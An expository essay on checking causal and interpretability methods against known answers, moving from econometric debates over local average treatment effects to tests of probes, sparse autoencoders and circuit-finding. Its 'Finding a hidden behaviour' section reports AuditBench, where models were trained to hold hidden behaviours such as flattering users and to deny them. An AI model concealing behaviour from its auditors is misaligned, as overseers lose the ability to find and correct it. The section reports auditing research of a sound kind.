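We can't tell from these figures whether naming a design helped, because the sample included quantitative research of any kind and Tyner and colleagues did not separate papers by design. Many natural experiments also can't be repeated. Lang points out that there was only one Mariel boatlift, and if a later wave of migration had a different effect, economists could not easily tell whether the first result was a fluke or the circumstances had changed.

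Tyner and colleagues add that a wrong interpretation can replicate if the original study and its replication share a confounding factor. Anyone with LaLonde's data and code, for example, would presumably have reproduced his seven closely matching estimates for women on welfare, all far too large.

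## Why did some economists object to narrow estimands?

Critics of the credibility revolution thought that economists were getting reliable answers to questions of little interest, a problem that reproducing a study cannot reveal. They objected mainly to the local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect on compliers, the people whose treatment an instrument changes. They also doubted that findings from one place would hold in another, and suspected that economists were choosing topics to suit their methods.

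James Heckman of the University of Chicago and Angus Deaton of Princeton made these complaints most forcefully, and Imbens replied to them in *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2009). Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Imbens had proved the LATE theorem with Angrist and Heckman had developed some of the selection models that did badly in LaLonde's test.

### Does the instrument choose the question?

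In *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, Deaton (2010) imagines that the World Bank wants to know whether China could reduce poverty by building more railway stations. Comparing cities with and without stations won't answer this, because stations tend to be built in prosperous places. So an economist looks for an instrument, such as a government decision to put some cities in a special infrastructure zone, or an earthquake that destroyed some of the stations.

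Even if we generously assume that both instruments are valid, they estimate different effects. The zone gives the average effect of a station in cities that built one because of the designation, while the earthquake gives the average effect in cities that lost one and did not rebuild it. The effect may be much larger in one group than in the other, so an economist who chooses an instrument also chooses which effect to estimate. Deaton objects that this reverses normal statistical practice, in which a researcher first defines the quantity she wants and then looks for a way to estimate it.

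He objects that nobody described the group of cities in advance. He also thinks the Bank most needs to understand the differences between cities, because they reflect the ways a station might reduce poverty. He does not mind that the effect is local, since many methods share that limitation.

Heckman (1997), in *Instrumental Variables*, objected that people often know something about their own likely gains that a researcher can't see, and act on it. Those who expect to gain most from a course may sign up without encouragement, so the people whom an instrument draws in will tend to gain less. In that case, Heckman argued, instrumental variables do not estimate the effects that matter for evaluating a programme, such as the average effect on everyone who took part. The objection does not apply to programmes where private knowledge of gains plays no part in people's decisions.

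Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, objects that LATE confuses defining an effect with identifying it. Defining an effect requires only a clear model of the choices and outcomes involved, while identifying it requires data. With LATE, the instrument used to identify the effect also defines it. Heckman and Urzua (2010), in *Comparing IV With Structural Models*, want economists to choose estimators by their ability to answer a well-posed economic question with minimal assumptions, a rule they call Marschak's Maxim after the economist Jacob Marschak.

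### A correct estimate that misleads the council

An example in *Using Instrumental Variables for Inference About Policy Relevant Treatment Parameters* (Mogstad, Santos and Torgovitsky, 2018), with invented numbers and a yes-or-no outcome, shows how much the choice of group can matter. To make it concrete, suppose the treatment is a bookkeeping course in a second town and the outcome is having a job a year later. With no invitation, 35 per cent of adults attend. A letter raises attendance to 60 per cent, and a letter with a free textbook raises it to 70 per cent.

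Rank the adults from the keenest (u = 0) to the most reluctant (u = 1). When 35 per cent attend, they are the people ranked up to 0.35. When the letter and textbook raise attendance to 70 per cent, the compliers are the people ranked between 0.35 and 0.70. The average effect on people at a given rank is the marginal treatment effect, or MTE, which Heckman developed with Edward Vytlacil. The example implies

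MTE(u) = 0.15 − 0.1u − 0.1u²

The course raises the keenest person's chance of a job by 15 percentage points. The gain shrinks as reluctance increases, and beyond a rank of about 0.82 the course does harm, perhaps because it takes time from looking for work. The LATE for any rise in attendance, from a share a to a share b, is the average of this curve over the people who join:

LATE(a, b) = (1 ÷ (b − a)) × ∫ MTE(u) du, taken from u = a to u = b

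| Attendance rises from | Average effect on those who join, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 35% to 60% | +7.9 |
| 60% to 70% | +4.3 |
| 35% to 70% | +6.9 |
| 70% to 90% | +0.6 |
| 70% to 100% | −0.8 |

An economist compares adults who got nothing with adults who got the letter and textbook, and correctly reports a gain of 6.9 points. Suppose the council already sends everyone the letter and textbook, and now makes the course compulsory. The remaining 30 per cent of adults join, and their chance of a job falls by 0.8 points on average. The economist could not have predicted this fall by using a larger sample or a cleaner lottery.

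The average effect on the whole town would not have helped either. It is +6.7 points, because it includes the keenest people, who attend whatever the council does. The council needs the average effect on the people whose attendance its decision changes. Heckman and Vytlacil call this the policy-relevant treatment effect:

(average outcome under the new policy − average outcome under the old) ÷ (share treated under the new policy − share treated under the old)

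If the council were instead deciding whether to start sending everyone the letter and textbook, this quantity would equal the economist's LATE. An estimate that is exactly right for one decision can therefore have the wrong sign for another.

An instrumental-variables estimate can be further from a policy's effect than an ordinary regression, as Heckman and Vytlacil warned in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, but in this example it is closer. If the council raised attendance from 35 to 90 per cent, the true effect on those who joined would be 4.6 points. The instrumental-variables estimate that uses all three levels of encouragement is 7.4 points, and the ordinary regression estimate is 25.3.

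### Why report a local effect at all?

Imbens agrees that LATE is often not what a researcher set out to learn, but he reports it because the data can support it. He also calls instrumental variables a distinct second best to a randomised experiment.

Imbens's example is Angrist's study of the Vietnam draft lottery. If the government wants to compensate men whom the draft forced to serve, the compliers are the right group to study. If it is considering a universal draft, it needs the effect on everyone, including men whose poor health kept them out of the army whatever their lottery number. Those men never served, so no data from the period show what they would have earned after serving, and any estimate for them requires further assumptions. Imbens is happy for economists to make those assumptions but wants them to report the result separately from the LATE.

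A stricter economist might refuse to extrapolate and report only the range of average effects for the whole population that is consistent with the data. Imbens replies that this can hide useful information, and a variation on his drug trial example shows why. In each of two trials, half of the patients would take the drug if offered it and half would refuse, and patients who aren't offered the drug can't get it.

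| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliers' survival without the drug | 50% | 25% |
| Compliers' survival with the drug | 25% | 50% |
| Refusers' survival, without the drug | 25% | 75% |
| Possible average effect on all patients, in points | −25 to +25 | −25 to +25 |

The drug might kill or save every refuser, so the range in the last row is wide, and it is the same in both trials. But the drug harmed the compliers in Trial A and helped them in Trial B. A regulator would surely want to know that before approving the drug for general use.

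This is a good reason to report the LATE, but it does not fully answer Deaton's objection. In the bookkeeping example, a council that had only the LATE would still have made the wrong decision about compulsory attendance.

The two camps disagree less about compliers than their language suggests. In *On Heckits, LATE, and Numerical Equivalence*, Kline and Walters proved that a widely used class of selection models, including Heckman's two-step method, gives estimates of LATE that are algebraically equivalent to the instrumental-variables estimate. Economists who use the two approaches can therefore agree on the average effect for compliers and differ only over what to infer about everyone else.

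### Putting the policy question first

Mogstad and colleagues offer a way to make that inference in the order Deaton wanted, starting with the policy effect the researcher wants to know. She then considers every pair of curves that fits the observed data, with one curve for outcomes with the treatment and one for outcomes without it, and finds the largest and smallest policy effects these pairs imply. Every pair must reproduce the LATE, so the extrapolation cannot contradict what the instrument has already identified.

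They applied this to the rise in attendance from 35 to 90 per cent, where the true effect is 4.6 points.

| Information used | Possible effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The single instrumental-variables estimate | −42.1 to +50.0 |
| Everything relevant in the data | −13.8 to +40.7 |
| The same, assuming that outcomes fall smoothly as reluctance rises | 0 to +6.7 |

The second range is still wide because nobody ranked above 0.70 took the course, so their employment rate if they had taken it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The third range is much narrower because it adds two assumptions: that more reluctant people have worse job prospects both with and without the course, and that those prospects change gradually as reluctance increases. Mogstad and colleagues constructed the example so that both are true. In a real town, the economist would have to defend them much as she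 defends an exclusion restriction.

She could also ask about a smaller increase in attendance. Bounds on the effect of raising it to 75 per cent would be tighter than bounds on the effect of raising it to 90 per cent, because fewer of the people involved would be outside her evidence. The method thus lets readers see how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from each assumption.

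The policy-relevant effect addresses the complaint that the instrument determines the question, but only for policies that change who takes part without changing the effects of taking part. A town that trained thousands of extra bookkeepers might push down bookkeepers' pay. Every potential outcome would then change, and the curve estimated from a small programme would no longer apply. Heckman acknowledges that the usual version of the policy-relevant effect assumes there is no such feedback.

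### Will the result hold somewhere else?

A trial that enrolled every adult in one town would not be limited to compliers, but it would still describe only one town in one year. Deaton accepts that a well-run trial gives a convincing estimate of a project's average effect, but he thinks the result is too narrow and too local to tell governments what works. He draws on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, with whom he later wrote a longer critique of randomised trials, and wants researchers to study why projects succeed. If a project reduces poverty by letting farmers reach a market, for example, an official elsewhere can at least check whether her farmers lack one.

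Imbens concedes that economic findings carry over to new settings less reliably than medical ones. A vaccine that prevents infection with a strain of HIV in the United States would very probably work against the same strain in Africa, but a reform that raises test scores in England may fail in American schools, which are organised differently.

Angrist and Pischke reply that all evidence is local, because it comes from a particular time and place. Fitting an elaborate economic model to the data does not make the data more representative. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks models avoid the problem, but it doesn't make any single result apply more widely. For that, they rely on repeated studies in different settings. Angrist has studied veterans of the Second World War, the Vietnam era and the first Gulf War, and found that military service generally lowers later civilian earnings,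 at least for white men. Economic theory helps explain the pattern. Soldiers miss years of civilian work experience, which matter most early in a career, and the losses do fade with time.

For their other example, class size, Angrist and Pischke reported in 2010 that studies from several rich countries agreed closely, with some exceptions. Cutting a class by ten pupils raised test scores by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. One of the agreeing studies used Maimonides' rule in Israel, and its result did not hold for later pupils. Repeating the study therefore undermined the general claim. Angrist and Pischke had explained why military service lowers earnings and when the loss should be largest, but they gave no comparable explanation for class size, so readers had little basis for predicting where the benefit would disappear. That supports Deaton's case for studying mechanisms.

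Officials usually have to decide before the evidence is complete. Imbens imagines California considering a 10 per cent cut in class sizes, with three studies to draw on. A Connecticut study, which used natural variation in the number of children in each year group, comes from the setting most like California's, but the Tennessee experiment and the Israeli study better support a causal interpretation. Imbens would give some weight to all three, even if Californian researchers produced their own observational study.

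### Models and trials together

Economists can also use a trial to test a model before relying on its forecasts, as Imbens shows with a cap on the price of some product. Suppose a model fitted to data from Connecticut implies that raising the cap by one dollar changes a household's annual purchases by

−12 + 0.1 × (the state's average income, in thousands of dollars)

The model predicts a fall of 6 units in Tennessee, using an invented average income of $60,000. If a trial there finds a fall of about 6, economists have more reason to trust the model's forecast for California, which is a fall of 4 at an average income of $80,000. If the trial finds a fall of 2, they should discard the forecast, but the trial's result remains valid for Tennessee. Even a correct prediction for Tennessee only partly supports the California forecast, because California may differ in some way that the model leaves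 out.

The record of such tests is mixed. Heckman cites work he did with Joseph Hotz in 1989 on the programme LaLonde had studied. They rejected models that failed to fit earnings from before the programme, and the estimates from the remaining models closely matched the trial's. But LaLonde had shown that estimates can pass a similar check and still be badly wrong. Merger simulations have also often predicted prices inaccurately. Heckman grants that structural models are harder to replicate and to test for sensitivity than the designs he criticises.

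Models of how people make choices can help forecast the effects of policies nobody has tried. Suppose economists want to know how many more people would go to college if graduates' pay rose, but that pay has never varied in their data. If students weigh the expected gain against the cost, a $1,000 cut in tuition should affect their choice as much as a $1,000 increase in the expected gain, so economists can use past changes in tuition to forecast the response. A trial of some other college policy would not provide this forecast without a similar assumption about how students choose.

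Pooling trials from many sites requires less theory. With enough trials, researchers can estimate how an effect changes with local income or schooling, then predict it for a new place. Imbens recommends choosing sites that differ, because after a trial in Tennessee, a second one in a similar state would add little. Repeating an observational study is less useful, since people may select themselves into a programme in the same way everywhere, which would bias each study in the same way.

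Even when researchers run trials, they can disagree about why results differ between sites. Researchers in India found that a teaching programme had different effects in two locations, and suggested that pupils' initial reading ability explained the difference. Deaton objected that random assignment did not justify this conclusion, because the comparison was not in the original plan. Imbens accepted the point but thought researchers use such guesses to decide what to test next.

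### Do economists avoid questions they cannot identify?

In 2007 the journalist Noam Scheiber wrote in *The New Republic* that young economists were neglecting poverty and unemployment to study television game shows. Angrist and Pischke quote one of the economists he interviewed, Raj Chetty, who said that "people think about the question less than the method". Christopher Ruhm later complained of "identification police" and suggested that economists may overvalue confidence in a result relative to the importance of its topic. In 2020 George Akerlof argued that economics as a whole rewards "hard", precise work over "soft" work, and that this leads to "sins of omission", in which economists ignore important problems that are difficult to treat precisely.

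Angrist and Pischke answer that a study in a narrow setting can still address an important question. A study of gym memberships can test whether people put too much weight on the present, which matters for much larger decisions. In an experiment, bicycle messengers in Zurich received a higher commission for one month. Their response helped researchers measure how much people shift their work towards periods of higher pay, a quantity that economic theory defines for workers in general.

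They also list studies of large subjects, including the slave trade's effect on African growth, the costs of climate change, and whether foreign aid makes countries grow faster. The aid example is weak because it uses historical ties between donors and recipients as instruments, and Deaton argues that such instruments can't be valid. A former colony may receive more aid from its old ruler, but colonial rule also left behind institutions and infrastructure that affect growth directly. There may be no sound design for studying the effect of aid on growth.

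Imbens takes the charge more seriously than Angrist and Pischke do. His main concern about the movement is that researchers may avoid questions where randomisation is difficult or impossible, such as the effects of macroeconomic policy. He points out that scientists took a long time to accept that smoking causes lung cancer, but they did so without a direct experiment. Angrist and Pischke want to give well-designed studies the most weight and treat other evidence as provisional. A reader who applied that rule too strictly might have waited too long to accept the evidence on smoking.

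A list of good studies on important topics can't settle the matter, because it leaves out the studies economists decided not to attempt. Industrial organisation gives some indirect evidence. Economists in that field kept studying proposed mergers because regulators needed answers, but the field had adopted less of the new norm.

### An argument that has narrowed

The tone of the dispute has softened. In his November 2019 essay *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, Deaton wrote that supporters and critics of trials had learned from one another, at least to an extent. He had already welcomed development economists' growing interest in testing mechanisms. But he has not accepted Imbens's view that experiments belong at the top of a hierarchy of evidence. In a later paper with the same title, he maintains that trials have no unique advantages or disadvantages, and that the most troubling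 questions about them are ethical.

The objection about who chooses the question is technically the closest to being solved. An economist can now state a policy effect, report the local average treatment effect (LATE), and show what further assumptions she needs to infer the policy effect from the LATE. Whether a result will hold elsewhere is still an empirical question, and it is expensive to investigate.

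None of these techniques helps researchers choose topics, because they use them only after deciding what to study. Changing which topics they choose would require hiring committees, editors and funders to give more credit for uncertain answers to important questions.

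## How do interpretability methods fare when the right answer is known?

LaLonde could show that economists' estimators were unreliable because he already knew the right answer from a randomized experiment. Interpretability researchers rarely have such a benchmark. Nobody has an independent account of how GPT-2 completes a sentence, so researchers usually judge an explanation by how well it fits the model's behaviour. To test the methods themselves, they have to create cases where they know what a method should find. They can run it on a network that has learned nothing, or build a mechanism into a network and see whether the method locates it. Where they can do neither, they can at least check whether a much simpler method works just as well.

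### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the photographs. The analysis tested each spot separately, and with enough tests some will come out positive by chance. Correcting for the number of tests would have removed the finding.

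*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing about English, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, they found the directions in which the activations varied most and tested whether each direction correlated with the review being positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5 per cent threshold. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, and they expect these correlations to vanish when it is applied.

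They also found that a simple probe trained on the random network's activations predicted sentiment better than chance, even for sentences outside its training data. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove this result, because the signal is real. Random layers scramble the words of a review, but a word like "awful" is scrambled in much the same way each time, so a probe can still learn which patterns go with bad reviews. The information comes from the text, and a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network computes sentiment.

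The problem predates today's language models. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's prediction. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, the maps could still look plausible after the researchers had randomised the model's weights. Such a map can't show what the model learned. Around the same time, other researchers found that probes could recover linguistic information from randomised networks with surprisingly high accuracy.

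### Comparing a result with random networks

The proposed remedy is to compare a finding with what the same method reports on randomised control networks, which have the same architecture but random weights. The researcher first records a score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. She then makes B random networks, repeats the whole analysis on each one, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

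If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01. If seven do, p is 8 ÷ 101, or about 0.08, and the finding is not significant at the 5 per cent level. Twenty random networks are the fewest that can give a significant result, since 1 ÷ 21 is about 0.048. Bound, Jaeger and Baker used random birth quarters for the same purpose in checking Angrist and Krueger's study of schooling.

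*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with a naive guess | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Much better in every layer | No layer clearly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Much better | Better in the final layers |

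In the third experiment, the researchers kept the model's trained embeddings (its starting representations of words) and randomised only the layers that process them. A probe could explain about 45 per cent of the variation in places' coordinates from the embeddings alone, and still about 38 per cent after the random layers. It did better with the trained layers, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. So the trained layers do add some geographical information as they process a place name, but much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

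BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. Its later layers outperformed the random networks by more than its earlier layers did, though not by enough to pass the test. Individual words also reveal the tone of most film reviews, so a random network is hard to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests trying a task where a probe cannot read the answer directly from the words.

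Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. It shows that training affected the score, but a researcher could still explain that effect incorrectly.

### Sparse autoencoders with nothing to find

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. To score a feature, they had another language model describe what activates it. They then gave that model passages with some words marked, and it judged from the description alone whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The score, known as AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. It is 0.5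 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell close to 0.5 only when the researchers replaced every word with new random noise each time it appeared. Trained and random models were easier to tell apart when the models were small, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear gap.

A typical feature in the random models responded to one or a few words, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. But a description such as "active on the word Tuesday" earns a high score because it is accurate for a random network and easy to check. The score measures whether the description fits the feature. Heap and colleagues want researchers to measure abstractness separately and to include random models routinely.

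In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction among the model's activations. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, the directions could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. These are their headline scores, mainly from a small model in Google's Gemma 2 family.

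| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to what the model recalls | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good result on these four measures is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses. This doesn't show that fully trained SAEs find nothing, because the partly frozen SAEs also had considerable room to learn. Training still fitted the other half of each SAE around the frozen half, and in the third version a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point.

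### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from features they chose, so they knew which features an SAE should find. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 planted features. They tested four popular types of SAE and set each one to the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. Nobody knows either number for a real model.

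When all the features were equally common, a type called TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, which shows that the data held enough information to find them. The other three types recovered almost none. They had learned different directions, which still explained about 67 per cent of the variation in the data.

In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. LaLonde's seven closely matching estimates for women on welfare were similarly misleading. The artificial data also matched the theory behind SAEs exactly, since every activation was a sum of a few features. Real activations may not be, so the failures are more informative than TopK's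 success.

### Planted circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included one network with a planted circuit in *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods. They trained the network to complete "John and Mary" sentences through connections they had specified. Each method ranked all the network's connections by importance, and its AUROC was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it.

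Ordinary models have no such answer key, so the benchmark scores circuits in those models by faithfulness. Let m measure how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer that would fit an altered prompt. The researcher keeps a circuit C running normally and gives the rest of the network N the values it would have on the altered prompt. Faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅))

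where ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference. Mueller and colleagues calculated f for circuits of many sizes and averaged the distance from 1, so a lower score is better. The table compares some of the methods on the planted circuit and on GPT-2, for the same task.

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance from full model (lower is better) |
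|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimating the effects of patching in several small steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Estimating them in one step, with average values as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Tracing similar activations, with no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Patching each connection in turn gave the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than a random ranking on the planted circuit. The one-step estimate with average values scored poorly on GPT-2 but second-best on the planted circuit. A high faithfulness score in one network evidently did not guarantee that the same method would find the true circuit in another.

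Part of the explanation may be practical. Mueller and colleagues ran the exact patching method on fewer examples because it was slow, and changing one connection at a time can miss effects that appear only when several change together. They also planted only one circuit, for one task, which is too little to rank the methods confidently.

More planted circuits would help, but the field has focused on faithfulness scores, which measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's output. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team repeatedly resampled the data and dropped connections whose estimated effect kept switching between positive and negative, while another averaged the results of several existing methods. Many of the entries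 equalled or slightly improved on the best earlier faithfulness scores. None has a reported score on the planted circuit, so it is unclear whether the new methods are better at finding true circuits or only at reproducing the model's output.

### Do simpler methods work as well?

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with methods that need less compute on two practical tasks, detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. They took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features and had a language model write passages with and without each one. For steering, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

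| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

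Difference in means, a very simple method, subtracts the average activation on passages without the concept from the average on passages with it. It beat SAEs at both tasks. Counting words did nearly as well at detection without looking inside the model. The vocabulary of the artificial passages apparently revealed their concepts, so the benchmark's detection results are weak evidence of what any method reveals about a model's internals.

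Steering is a more demanding test than detection because it requires a causal effect. The linear probe was almost the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. A direction that detects a concept very well can therefore be nearly useless for changing what the model does.

The SAEs' weakness at detection came largely from the published descriptions of their features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions tended to focus on single words and miss broader ideas. When they used labelled examples to choose the feature instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

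Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched SAE features to the topic tags that users put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. On several topics, these features steered a Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though not as well as a written instruction. The features often had the effect their tags suggested, even when the researchers had chosen them only for their association with the tag.

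The comparison with LoRA is less favourable to SAEs than it sounds, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Written instructions worked better with the new, simpler topics than with the original concepts, and LoRA might have as well. Jørgensen and Hansen's results are good evidence that some SAE features do what their labels suggest, but not that a typical feature does.

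Mueller and colleagues compared SAE features with a model's neurons, the raw numbers that an SAE is supposed to improve on. They hypothesised that a model answering a multiple-choice question first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. If some features hold the position, copying their values from another question should change the answer in a predictable way. In a Gemma model answering school science questions, this worked 54 per cent of the time with SAE features, 63 per cent with neurons and 76 per cent with directions trained for the purpose.

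The researchers also looked for the step of carrying the one in addition. In the same model, each method succeeded only about a third of the time. Nobody knows whether the model carries the one, so the methods may have missed the step, or the model may add numbers in some other way. Comparing the methods with each other can't show which explanation is right unless researchers already know how the model adds.

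### Two corrections from within the field

A patch can change the answer through a route that the unpatched model does not use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda explained how this illusion arises in subspace patching, which replaces an activation only along a chosen direction. Suppose a network has three internal values, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs 2*b* + *c*, where a positive output means "Paris". Both *a* and *c* vary with the landmark in the prompt, but *a* has no effect on the output. Changing *b* would affect the output, but *b* is always zero, so *c* alone determines the answer.

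| Prompt | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (Paris) |
| Colosseum | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (Rome) |
| Colosseum, patched along a + b | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 (Paris) |

A researcher who doesn't know the wiring might choose the direction in which a and b rise together. The sum a + b is 1 for the Louvre and −1 for the Colosseum, so the patch raises it by 2, adding 1 to a and 1 to b. The answer switches to "Paris" and the patch looks like a complete success. But the unpatched network relies entirely on c, and the patch worked by giving b a value it never normally has. Patching a alone would have done nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching b alone would have done nothing because b is zero for both prompts.

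Lin and Liu count this among the clearest cases in which a method passes its own test but the causal claim is wrong. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov's team had defined an illusion too broadly, because the definition would also reject explanations that seem sound. They attributed the illusions the team had found in real models to how it trained and evaluated its patches. The two groups disagree about how to recognise an illusion and how often one occurs in practice. The arithmetic above holds whichever group is right, so a successful patch along a freely chosen direction is not enough to locate a mechanism.

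The other correction is Lin and Liu's conclusion that SAEs do not recover a model's true set of features. Patrick Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. Lin and Liu report that about a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller one.

The missing third does not establish that by itself, because a smaller SAE has room for fewer features, and the experiment with planted features suggests that SAEs find the most common ones first. Both SAEs could be finding features from the same true list, with the larger one finding more of them. A second finding by Leask's team is stronger evidence against the hope. They could break features from the larger SAE into combinations of simpler ones, so the larger SAE had not reached the basic units either.

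Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose have since reported that even SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists this instability among the known failure modes of SAEs. These comparisons are closer to Leamer's sensitivity analysis than to LaLonde's test. They show that the answer depends on the researcher's choices, but they can't show which choice, if any, was right, because the right answer isn't known.

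### Finding a hidden behaviour

Some researchers plant a behaviour instead of a mechanism, then ask an investigator to discover it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or secretly favouring a particular country. They taught half the models their behaviour through example conversations and half through documents describing it, then trained all of them not to admit to it.

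The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each trial, it could chat with the model under investigation and use at most one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It had another language model write many varied openings of a text for the model under investigation to continue, and did not use that model's internals. Tools that read or changed internal activations helped less. SAEs made little difference for any group of models, and steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent.

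This tests the agent as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent. The agent might barely use the tool, fail to separate signal from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion. A stronger investigator might get more from the same SAEs. An agent can also guess correctly without understanding how the model produces the behaviour.

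How the researchers planted the behaviour affected the results at least as much as the choice of tool. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models taught with documents. On models taught with conversations, it helped only modestly, and most of the gain disappeared when the models had received the stronger training against confessing. The tools that used internal activations also helped more on models taught with documents. When the training against confessing was weaker, they raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but left it at about 34 per cent on models taught with conversations.

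A behaviour that emerged by accident in ordinary training might be easier to find than either kind, or much harder, and no one yet has a collection of such cases with known answers. LaLonde's test had the advantage of including the same kind of selection that economists faced in their ordinary work, because he did not control why the men in his comparison groups had not been in the programme.

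## What would an interpretability paper have to state?

Researchers who plant a mechanism in a network can check a method's answer against it. With an ordinary model they can't, so readers have to judge a claim by the argument for it, as they do in economics. Since 2025 several papers have proposed rules for that argument, and most start from the difference between validation and identification. A researcher validates an explanation by showing that it matches the network's behaviour in the tests she ran. She identifies it only if, under her stated assumptions, no rival explanation would have matched equally well.

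*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) used networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour without error, and the parts of a single circuit could be interpreted as computing different things. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not identify a unique explanation either, because several algorithms matched perfectly and one algorithm could match in several places.

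Toy networks may exaggerate the problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined pretrained language models from three families and tested every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would normally report. Alternatives to that group were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Five disclosures

Lin and Liu do not want interpretability researchers to copy economists' designs, only their habit of stating what a causal claim depends on. Under their protocol, authors would:

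1. say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association;
2. name the identification strategy behind any causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
4. for each core assumption, give a test that it could fail, an analysis of how the results change without it, or a finding that would count against it;
5. explain what happens to the conclusions if an assumption is wrong.

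The paper's opening summary is milder on the fourth point and asks authors to test or stress at least one assumption.

Lin and Liu also list what each common method takes for granted.

| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption that the evidence doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The output changes | No other route produces the behaviour, and the patch did not activate an idle one |
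| Steering with an SAE feature | The behaviour changes | The SAE's features are the model's own basic units |
| Matching a network to an algorithm | Both respond alike when internal values change | The search found a real correspondence and did not create one |
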